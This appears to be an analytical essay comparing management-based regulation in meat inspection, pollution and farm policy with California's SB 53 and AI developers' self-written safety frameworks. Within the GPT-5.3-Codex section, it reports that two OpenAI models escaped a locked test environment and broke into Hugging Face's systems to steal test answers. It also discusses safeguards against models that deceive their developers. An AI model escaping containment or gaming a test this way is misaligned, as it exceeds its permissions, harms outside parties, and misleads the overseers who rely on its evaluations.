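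Even with both duties, the factory can write a plan that leaves out the $2 million measure. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards only a firm's own experts would notice are also the ones it can most easily hide. They think most firms probably don't have enough reason either to plan or to carry out a costly plan, so the regulator has to be able to judge both.

American meat inspection shows how difficult it is for a regulator to judge a firm's safety plan. In the late 1990s the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each and keep records. The department had inspectors in every plant, but their traditional job was to look at and smell carcasses. They could check whether a plant followed its plan but not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in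 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, nearly all of them involving an incomplete analysis of hazards.

Yet Salmonella became 10 to 60 percent less common in the products sampled, depending on the type of meat. Poor formal compliance coincided with progress toward the goal, the reverse of what happened with greening. The decline can't all be attributed to the plans, because the department had also introduced limits on Salmonella and the figures compare only before and after. But an incomplete plan may have been better than none, and sampling gave the regulator a way to find failures that its inspectors missed.

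### Pollution plans in 14 states

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides better evidence on required plans because it has a comparison group. During the 1990s, 14 American states adopted rules that made factories review their processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing toxic pollution. Bennear compared manufacturing plants under these rules with plants that were not, using data on just over 31,000 plants in all. The total pounds of toxic chemicals released fell more at the plants that had to plan. These plants were also more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

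The comparison matters because pollution was falling elsewhere too. Massachusetts reported that its toxic emissions fell 87 percent between 1990 and 1999 and partly credited its planning law. But Coglianese and Lazer note that many New England states also did better than the national average, even without comparable laws.

The study's main weakness is that it relies on what factories reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a national register of chemical releases. Factories have to report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount of it. If a factory cut its use of a solvent from just above that limit to just below it, its reported releases could drop to zero although its real releases had barely changed. Stavins and Miller summarise a companion study of Massachusetts, which attributed up to 40 percent of the decline in the state's reported releases to this effect.

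The 40 percent figure is an upper estimate for one state, and it doesn't mean that 40 percent of Bennear's effect is false. Factories in the comparison states also dropped below reporting limits, so the comparison would exaggerate the benefit only if factories in the planning states dropped below them more often. They may have, if falling below a limit also exempted them from planning.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that state programmes that increased monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the figures. Programmes that made pollution prevention cheaper led to significant reductions. This fits the earlier argument that lowering the cost of real compliance is safer than relying on penalties alone.

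Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude from research that plans and similar management requirements can improve environmental performance, but not by enough, or reliably enough, to be society's main approach to protecting the environment. One reason is that managers differ. In a study of paper mills that they describe, some managers looked for improvements beyond what the law required, while others resisted even their basic legal duties. A planning rule adds little for the first group, and the second can comply just by writing a plan.

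### Farm plans on the Delmarva Peninsula

A plan's effect on conduct is hardest to judge when the work takes place in thousands of separate fields. In 1997 large numbers of fish died in waters along the eastern shore of Chesapeake Bay, and investigators linked the deaths to poultry manure, a diagnosis that remains disputed. Maryland, Delaware and Virginia responded by requiring nutrient management plans, though Virginia required them only of poultry growers. The plans set how much fertiliser and manure a farmer may apply to each field, in what form, when and how.

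For *Regulating Farmer Nutrient Management* (2015), Perez interviewed 60 farmers on the peninsula who grew corn and used poultry manure, along with 68 officials and other people involved in the policy. Her article *Regulating Farmers* (2011), in the magazine Choices, reported the official compliance figures.

| | Maryland | Delaware | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms covered | Almost all | Almost all | Poultry growers |
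| Plans at the first deadline | 30% of farmers, when all were due | Over 40% of eligible acres, when 20% of farmers were due | Nearly all growers |
| Plans by 2008 | Nearly all farmers | 70% of eligible acres | Nearly all growers |
| Farms inspected each year | About 8% | 2% | About 90% |
| Inspected farms in compliance | About 65% | About 80% | About 80% |

Delaware let a commission made up mainly of farmers write and enforce its rules, and farmers came forward sooner than in Maryland. Maryland farmers felt unfairly blamed for the fish deaths and resisted, but years of warning letters and small fines brought almost all of them into formal compliance. Delaware did little to pursue farmers who held out, so its compliance was less complete. Virginia had an easier task because most of its poultry growers had no crops and needed only a document naming the farmer who would take their manure.

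Having a plan did not ensure that farmers followed it. Farmers in the interviews commonly had a current plan, tested their soil and manure, and split their nitrogen fertiliser into several applications. In all three states, 60 percent or fewer reported each of several other basic practices, including keeping manure away from streams, not spreading it in winter, calibrating the spreader often, and allowing for nitrogen already in the soil. Three of the four common practices leave a document that a farmer can show an inspector, while keeping manure away from streams does not.

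Inspectors couldn't see how much manure a farmer had spread months earlier, so they worked it out from fertiliser receipts and records of manure transport. Most of the violations they recorded were for outdated plans. Some farmers told Perez that they kept "double books", with one plan for the inspector and another for themselves. Others entered unrealistically high expected yields to justify more fertiliser, so even a farmer who followed the plan exactly would apply too much. These anecdotes show that evasion was easy, but not how common it was. Perez concluded that following the plans was largely voluntary.

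The laws still probably did some good. Many farmers said that since the laws took effect they had applied less manure, bought less phosphorus fertiliser and tested more often. These are self-reports without a comparison group, but some of the changes would also have saved the farmers money. Where farmers saw no such advantage, they often rejected the plan's reasoning. Many wanted to fertilise for the largest possible harvest, whereas the plans used each field's average yield in its best three of five years.

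Maryland also required poultry companies to add phytase, an enzyme that lowers the phosphorus content of manure, to chicken feed. Choices cites this as a change with a major environmental effect. This required practice applies to a few companies instead of thousands of fields, and a regulator can check feed far more easily than what a farmer spread last winter. Perez advised states that choose to regulate to prefer practices that inspectors can easily verify. It can therefore make sense to require a practice at one point in the supply chain and a plan at another, even for the same pollution problem.

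### When nobody can safely wait for the result

If a river stays dirty, officials can tighten the manure rules the following year. They can't wait for a chemical plant to explode or an offshore platform to be lost before correcting the rules. Such disasters are also too rare for a few years without one to show that a site is safe.

Smaller, more frequent accidents are not a reliable guide to the risk of major ones, so a regulator that rewarded a low injury rate might miss that risk. The National Academies warn that reducing ordinary injuries on offshore platforms may have little effect on the causes of fires, explosions and capsizings, which arise from many factors acting together.

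Required plans suit these hazards best when combined with other rules. Where a cause such as corrosion is well understood, the regulator should require the practice that prevents it. Where the regulator can measure a warning sign, it can set a limit, as American rules do for pipeline pressure. The plan should cover the remaining dangers, especially those that depend on the site or on how several failures combine. The National Academies say that regulators usually combine management requirements with more specific rules, and stress that regulators need to be able to audit and inspect.

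Since 1992, American plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals have had to analyse what could go wrong and write procedures to prevent it. The EPA added similar rules in 1996, which require the procedures to cover situations such as start-up and emergency shutdown. Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that safety practices improved. They also report that the industry's damage claims fell 40 percent between 1987 and 1997, but half of that period came before the first rule, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed.

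A bad plan for preventing a rare disaster is also more dangerous than a bad plan for a meat plant, where samples can reveal contamination that the plan overlooked. When disasters are rare, the first clear evidence that the plan missed a hazard may be the disaster itself. The regulator, or someone else with the expertise, therefore needs to judge the plan before the dangerous activity begins. The same is true of AI safety frameworks.

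Advance review takes a lot of skilled work. Canada approves fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the American regulator, which has fewer resources for the task, reviews them during later inspections. In 2002, officials in the two largest American meat inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. A regulator with a few large firms could manage advance review more easily, provided that it can hire people who understand the hazard as well as the firms do.

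## Judging a safety framework that the firm wrote itself

SB 53 holds developers to safety frameworks they write themselves, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. If a developer promises to stop training any model that fails a certain test, outsiders may catch it breaking that promise, but if it only promises to consider appropriate steps, almost anything it does will comply.

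Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for producing only disclosure of what developers intend, when catastrophic risks call for verified compliance. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports the policy writer Dean Ball's view that the law's open wording is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. Both points are reasonable, and they mean that the law is about as strong as the documents developers write under it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers American state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law, so regulators will probably have to judge developers' own documents for some time.

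### Reading a framework clause by clause

For each clause, a reader should ask who must act, what triggers the duty, what action it requires, how much the company decides for itself, and who can overrule the decision. OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is a good example to apply these questions to.

The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

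| Clause | Trigger | Required action | What OpenAI decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | OpenAI plans to release a model that the framework covers | Run a set of automated tests and report the results internally | Which tests to run |
| High ability | OpenAI concludes that a model has crossed the threshold | Before release, add safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Whether the model has crossed it, and what is sufficient |
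| Critical ability | OpenAI concludes that a model has crossed the threshold | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Whether the model has crossed it, what is adequate and when to resume |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "deems" that a release warrants deeper tests | Work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" | Whether to do it at all |

The testing clause is the firmest, because anyone with access to the company's records could check whether the tests took place. The clause on outside testing is the weakest. The duty to halt development lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, which could be before it has built them. Another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so a fair reader has to consider both.

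The same people decide in every row. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can accept or reject the group's recommendations, or decide without consulting the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

### What Coggins and colleagues found

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed the same document using affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy, difficult or impossible for its users. They asked whether each clause allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. These categories are in rising order of strength, and a demand differs from a request in that people can't work around it.

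An analysis of OpenAI's framework found that it requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks but doesn't require any evaluation. It also found that the framework encourages the release of models with a "Medium" ability to cause severe harm and allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so.

The text supports the third finding best, because it is explicit that the advisory group cannot "filibuster" a decision by the company's leaders. The board's power to reverse such a decision is a formal limit on the leaders, but Coggins and colleagues doubt that it would work, because OpenAI's board tried and failed to hold the chief executive to account in 2023.

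The finding about Medium models is weaker because it relies on OpenAI's removal of the labels "low" and "medium", which the company said had played no part in its operations. The "medium" label triggered no safeguards, so removing it leaves these models free for release, and "allows" would describe the clause better than "encourages".

To measure how many risks the framework covers, Coggins and colleagues compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 groups. OpenAI prioritized evaluating risks in only three groups. But the framework is meant for the most severe harms, and Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI separately tests its models for many other problems, such as bias and false statements.

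They conclude that the framework demands nothing partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that reasoning no company document could demand anything, however strict its wording, so the finding doesn't distinguish strict frameworks from lax ones. They also apply the reasoning inconsistently, because they say the filibuster clause "refuses" the advisory group a veto, and their scheme treats a refusal as equal in strength to a demand. If a PDF can refuse the advisory group something, it should also be able to demand something of the chief executive.

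A defender of a voluntary document in 2025 could fairly have answered that the chief executive's authority backs the refusal, while nobody would enforce a duty on the chief executive. Under SB 53, the state can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its framework. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave this public accountability as one of its reasons for endorsing the bill. Coggins and colleagues say they did not systematically analyse the regulatory environment.

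A law can make a strict clause in a safety framework binding, but a clause that gives the company discretion still does so under the law. If a framework lets the chief executive reject a safeguard, rejecting it doesn't violate the framework. Reading the framework carefully therefore matters more once a law applies, because the wording determines what counts as a violation.

### Which document the law enforces

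In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its framework under California's law. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

The legal document describes its top tier of cyberattack ability in almost the same words as the Critical threshold, but it doesn't require OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI instead commits not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. It doesn't quantify acceptable risk. It promises "appropriate" safeguards and says that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. The assessment process covers released models, but it covers models in internal use only in some cases. The document has no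 tiers yet for harmful manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control are "exploratory".

Some clauses in OpenAI's framework are firm. OpenAI commits to testing covered models before release, and it repeats SB 53's requirements on reviewing the framework and publishing changes to it.

The legal document also refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes decisions, and describes the two documents together as setting out OpenAI's practices. A state lawyer might argue that this makes the older promises enforceable, including the promise to halt. OpenAI could reply that it named only one document as its legal framework. Until a court or the legislature settles this, nobody can be sure which promises the law covers.

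Anthropic also has two documents, its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework that it published shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says the framework covers risk assessment, its approach to safeguards, security and incident response, and reflects practices it has followed for years. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can describe its current practices in detail without promising to continue them.

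Keeping two documents can preserve a company's most ambitious commitments, which its lawyers would probably cut if every sentence of the voluntary policy exposed the company to a penalty. But customers and journalists may read the voluntary policy and assume that it is legally enforceable.

### Scores for 12 frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would reach 54 percent.

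| Area | Median score | Score from matching the best competitor on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy arrangements that other industries have used for decades. Yet the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI are harder to copy from elsewhere, because researchers are still developing them.

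Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody has yet identified. All of them scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without giving a way to measure them. Their plans for preventing loss of control over a model mostly described research they intended to do. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for the most important actions, including pausing development.

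The 54 percent figure weakens the excuse that better promises are impractical, since at least one company has already made each of them. It doesn't prove that a single company could make them all. The scores measure which commitments a company has written down, not how good they are or whether it keeps them, so a careful company with a terse document would score badly. The researchers acknowledge both limits and the subjectivity of the scoring. Several developers changed their documents in 2026, after the scoring, so the results are a poor guide to how companies rank now.

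### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but activated "the associated safeguards" anyway.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 because it lacked safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework requires. The framework requires these safeguards before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High ability in cybersecurity. They are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them.

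In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it needed these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said that the safety report had clarified it. It also said that indirect tests and expert judgement, including that of the Safety Advisory Group, had not found such autonomy in the model, but that it had no definitive way to test for it.

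The framework does use the words "in conjunction with", but in a column that describes risks. According to that passage, a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls would be especially dangerous if it could also act autonomously. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, doesn't repeat the condition. A separate table requires a report on misalignment safeguards for a model with High ability in "any" tracked category, although this requirement appears in the row on long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading is therefore possible.

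Another passage counts against it. The framework lists a lack of autonomous ability among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with misalignment. That makes most sense if OpenAI has to make that argument in the report. If a lack of autonomy excused the company from the whole requirement, there would be little reason to list it. On balance the text favours the Midas Project, at least on the need for a report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

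OpenAI was also cautious about only one of the two conditions. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, but took a lack of evidence for autonomy as a reason to omit safeguards. A better clause would specify what happens when a test is inconclusive.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI acted on its own interpretation, and no official ruling came before the release or soon after it.

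The argument returned in July, when two other OpenAI models escaped from a locked test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) reported that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident makes the lack of a test for autonomy look more serious, though it doesn't settle what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

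The July incident also raised the question of whether the models had reached the Critical threshold. One way to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had crossed the threshold on a plain reading, but he conceded the flaws they had used might not be severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered the models Critical.

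A numerical trigger would have narrowed the dispute but not ruled it out. Gallagher describes how xAI, the developer of the Grok models, barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The numerical limit made the conflict easy for anyone to see, but the company could still claim an exemption because the clause didn't say clearly enough which models it covered.

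Google's case depended on what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an updated version of its Deep Think system, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied to the update, then added that it had carried out further safety evaluations. Gallagher's account of both cases comes from the group that raised the complaints, but the scores are enough to show why a framework has to define what counts as an update as well as what counts as a danger.

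### When OpenAI reached its own Critical threshold

A strict clause became expensive to follow in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on the 7th that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was developing. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

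Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model.

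Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked these events to the framework's promise to pause at the Critical threshold. If the promise did cause the slowdown, it is a good example of a self-written rule that changed a firm's conduct at real cost to the firm. It would also show that a promise can matter without clear legal force, because the document that OpenAI names as its legal framework does not include the duty to halt.

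It is harder to tell how much of the slowdown would have happened without the promise. The break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI a strong reason to improve security anyway, and the company cited both the incident and Astra's abilities. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

The pause was also narrower than the words "halt further development" suggest, since some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI could argue that it had by then specified adequate safeguards, as the clause requires, and was holding back only the work that didn't meet them, though it had decided for itself what was adequate. In 2025 it had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it still described an update as something it would do.

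### Changing the promise before breaking it

SB 53 lets a developer withdraw a promise it finds too burdensome, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Some revisions are sensible, because tests go out of date and companies learn which safeguards work. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification. When a company gives no reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or has lowered its standards.

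Under OpenAI's framework, if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

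OpenAI reasons that holding back its own model reduces the danger less when a rival's unsafe model is available. If criminals can already get help with cyberattacks from one model, strict controls on another prevent less harm. Announcing looser controls publicly is also better than loosening them silently. But OpenAI itself judges how much it would add to the risk, and the worse the rival's model is, the smaller that increase will look.

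Suppose that safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI's are rated 8, and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards rated 2. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with the same clause could also drop to 3, so the least careful company would in effect set the standard for everyone. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but only if OpenAI and the third company applied it strictly. Even without a formal adjustment, the Safety Advisory Group considers other companies' models when deciding whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient.

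Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the required safeguards were ready. According to Gallagher, version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

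Kaplan's reason is that a careful firm loses ground to careless ones, and OpenAI has described the same problem. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. The company said this hurt its competitive position, and that it often didn't know whether other developers followed comparable standards. It now wants shared standards so that more cautious developers aren't put at a disadvantage.

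Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave a different reason. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, because admitting they had them could mean a ruinous slowdown. He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

His argument resembles Livernois and McKenna's point that a firm may not report a breakdown if the fine for it is heavy. A required pause, like a heavy fine, penalizes a company for honest test results. Removing the pause could make test results more honest, but this reduces risk only if the company still acts on them, and it has promised less about what it will do under the new policy.

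A law that required every large developer to pause at the same threshold would address Kaplan's objection, at least among the companies it covered. Karnofsky's would remain, because each company would still have a reason to conclude that its own model was just below the threshold. To remove that incentive, someone other than the developer would have to run the tests or interpret the results.

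## Deciding who and what is exempt

Even a strict safety law covers only some developers, models and events, because legislators limit its scope through size thresholds, waivers and carve-outs. An exemption can spare firms pointless work while barely undermining the law's goal, or it can leave unregulated the conduct that causes most of the harm. It is often hard to tell in advance which it will do.

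### Hog farms just below the limit

In 2003 the EPA tightened its rules on how livestock farms handle and spread manure. The strictest rules apply to farms that reach a certain size, which is 2,500 animals for pigs close to market weight. A farmer planning a new site could avoid the strictest rules by keeping 2,499 pigs.

Sneeringer and Key (2012), in *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size*, looked for farmers who had done this. The two Department of Agriculture economists used the 2002 and 2007 national farm censuses and studied only farms that fatten pigs for slaughter, because the limit for those farms had stayed the same. If the new rules had no effect on farm size, the number of farms should change smoothly with size around the 2,500-pig limit. It did in 2002, but by 2007 there was a sharp break at the limit, with unexpectedly many farms just below it. Sneeringer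 and Key estimated that 8 percent of the potentially regulated farms near the limit had avoided regulation by staying under it, and up to 23 percent in some states.

Some of these farms might have stopped at that size even without the limit. A common type of American hog barn holds 1,200 pigs, so a farm with two barns has 2,400, just under the limit. Comparing 2007 with 2002 partly addresses this problem. Another test is whether farms cluster as strongly at 1,200 and 3,600, where stopping has no legal advantage.

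Most of the avoidance came from new farms that started just below the limit, according to *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011), the source of these figures. This makes sense because a farmer who has already paid for three barns gains little by emptying one, while a newcomer can build only two. A regulator who watched only for existing farms that shrank would have missed most of the avoidance.

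Firms have an incentive to stay just below an exemption limit when their costs jump at that limit. Suppose a farm earns $10 a year per pig, and the strict rules cost $5,000 a year for any farm with 2,500 pigs or more. With 2,499 pigs the farm earns $24,990, but with 2,500 it earns $20,000. It would need 2,999 pigs to earn $24,990 again, so the farmer has no reason to choose any size in between. If the rules instead cost $2 for each pig from the 2,500th onward, every extra pig would still add $8 to the farm's income, so no farmer would gain by stopping at 2,499. Few safety duties can be divided that finely, but legislators can introduce them in several small steps.

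The rules reduced pollution even though some farms stayed small to avoid them. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (2025) linked the regulatory records of Iowa's hog farms to water pollution monitors and found that the 2003 rules lowered ammonia concentrations downstream of large farms by 6 to 8 percentage points. Farms far above the limit were unlikely to shrink to 2,499 pigs. A farm that stays below the limit has weaker controls on its manure, but it also keeps fewer pigs than it otherwise would, and its owner gives up the lower costs of a larger operation.

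The 8 percent is a real loss, but a tolerable one if the farms above the limit produce most of the pollution. The EU's greening rules similarly exempted a majority of recipients, who worked only a small part of the land. A size threshold is much riskier when a small firm can do as much damage as a large one.

### Revenue and computing power

SB 53 has two size thresholds. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) met the thresholds when the governor signed the act, according to San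 Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025).

The act has since inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, as noted in Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027 and also uses a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's law also applies to large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) reports that it will require them to have annual independent audits from 2028.

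For AI, avoidance of these limits is so far only a prediction, because no study like the one on hog farms supports it. The revenue limit seems to give developers little reason to stay under it. Even if compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a developer at the limit, while the hog farm in the example lost a fifth of its profit. Few companies would turn away customers to save 1 percent of revenue. Splitting the company in two, as the dairy farmer did with her herd, wouldn't avoid the limit, because the act combines the revenue of affiliates.

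The computing limit is easier to stay under, since a developer decides how large a training run to do. It could stop just short of 10^26, or move work into steps that the definition doesn't clearly cover. For example, the act counts computing used to train and modify a model but doesn't mention computing used to generate the training data. A small developer would gain little from staying under the limit, because it has only the lighter duties anyway. A large developer would gain more, but might have to accept a weaker model.

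The more serious risk is that a developer below the limits builds a dangerous model without having tried to avoid them. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing power. A well-funded laboratory with no products could also train a very capable model without counting as large, because it has no revenue. Legislators acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need further legislation.

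Governor Gavin Newsom had made a similar argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. He warned that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53, which he signed a year later, is also limited to the largest models. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* credits the two thresholds with giving SB 53 a clear and narrow scope, but suggests that the definition of a frontier model could be better.

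California's Department of Technology must review both thresholds every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the act will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Outsiders can verify revenue fairly easily, at least for companies that publish accounts. Computing power is harder to verify because often only the developer knows how much it used, so a developer that says it stayed below 10^26 is in effect certifying its own exemption.

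### Waivers for farmers who drain wetlands

Waivers depend on an official's judgement, which can gradually change, as American wetland protection shows. Farmers sign a form certifying that they have not drained wetlands to grow crops. If they violate the rule, they can lose their federal farm benefits unless the Farm Service Agency decides they acted in good faith.

Officials rarely find a violation. GAO reported in 2021 that the conservation service identified fewer than five violators a year from 2014 through 2018 in North and South Dakota, the states with the most wetland. The two states have about 417,000 tracts of farmland. Officials randomly check about 1 percent of tracts a year, so a given tract has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a check (0.99^10).

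Such a low count could mean that nearly everyone obeys the rules or that inspectors miss most of those who don't. If the Dakotas receive a proportionate share of the checks, inspectors visit about 4,200 tracts there each year, and five violations would be 0.12 percent of them. The same recorded rate would imply about 500 tracts in violation across the two states if inspectors notice every violation, and about 5,000 if they notice one in ten.

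There is some evidence that farmers comply with the rules. They converted about 235,000 acres of wetland a year before 1985 and 27,000 acres a year between 1992 and 1997, according to GAO's *Agricultural Conservation* (2003). Economic conditions also influenced farmers, so the rules don't explain the whole decline, but violations were probably uncommon, given how fast conversion fell and how much farmers have to lose by breaking the rules.

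The same GAO report gives strong reasons to suspect poor detection as well. GAO surveyed the official responsible for compliance checks in each of the conservation service's roughly 2,500 field offices, and almost 80 percent replied. Nearly half of the offices were not carrying out at least one part of the rules as required:

- 36 percent did not always look for wetland violations during a check.
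- 19 percent did not always record a violation when a farmer had failed to adopt an important conservation practice.
- 16 percent did not always return to a farm the year after granting it a waiver.

GAO also visited 20 offices and found that staff in 14 of them did not always inspect when the soil was most exposed, such as at spring planting. Officials blamed a lack of staff and the low priority managers gave the work, and some disliked policing farmers they otherwise advised.

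The conservation service claimed that 98 percent of the tracts it checked complied. GAO objected that about 20 percent of the selected tracts, such as permanent rangeland, had little or no potential for a violation. Excluding those tracts raises the violation rate only from 2 percent (2 of 100 tracts) to 2.5 percent (2 of 80). The failures in the field offices cast much more doubt on the 98 percent figure, because nobody knows how many violations the inspectors overlooked.

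Farmers whom inspectors caught still had a good chance of keeping their money. From 1993 through 2001, the Farm Service Agency waived 4,948 of 8,118 violations, or 61 percent, and restored about $40 million of the $60 million that farmers stood to lose. From 2010 to 2018, it granted 243 of 301 requests for good-faith waivers, or 81 percent. The second figure covers only farmers who asked for a waiver, so the higher rate isn't evidence that the agency became more lenient.

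Committees of local farmers, elected by their neighbours, make these decisions. They may know better than a distant official whether someone made an honest mistake, but they also have to penalise their own neighbours. When GAO reviewed the subject again in 2006, it found that committees still felt pressure to grant most waivers because the violators were neighbours who might suffer financially. Of the 19 recent waivers GAO examined, 14 had no documents clearly explaining the decision.

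A high approval rate doesn't prove that the committees were wrong, because farmers who had knowingly broken the rules might not have applied, leaving mostly deserving cases. GAO gave stronger evidence of error in 2021, when it found that some committees had relied on weak justifications even when the farmer had earlier violations.

Easy waivers can also reduce detection. Conservation staff told GAO in 2003 that they had less reason to record violations when the other agency was likely to excuse them. In the firm's calculation, a rise in *w*, the chance of a waiver, can therefore lower *d*, the chance that a check identifies a failure. Official figures would then show fewer violations as enforcement weakened.

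The Department of Agriculture has fixed some of these problems. After the 2003 report, the conservation service introduced a web-based system that in January sends field offices a list of tracts to inspect and flags farms that received a waiver the year before. After the 2021 report, the Farm Service Agency told its offices to document their reasons for good-faith waivers more carefully. In March 2024 the conservation service added risk-based criteria to its method for choosing tracts, which should direct more visits to places where violations are likely.

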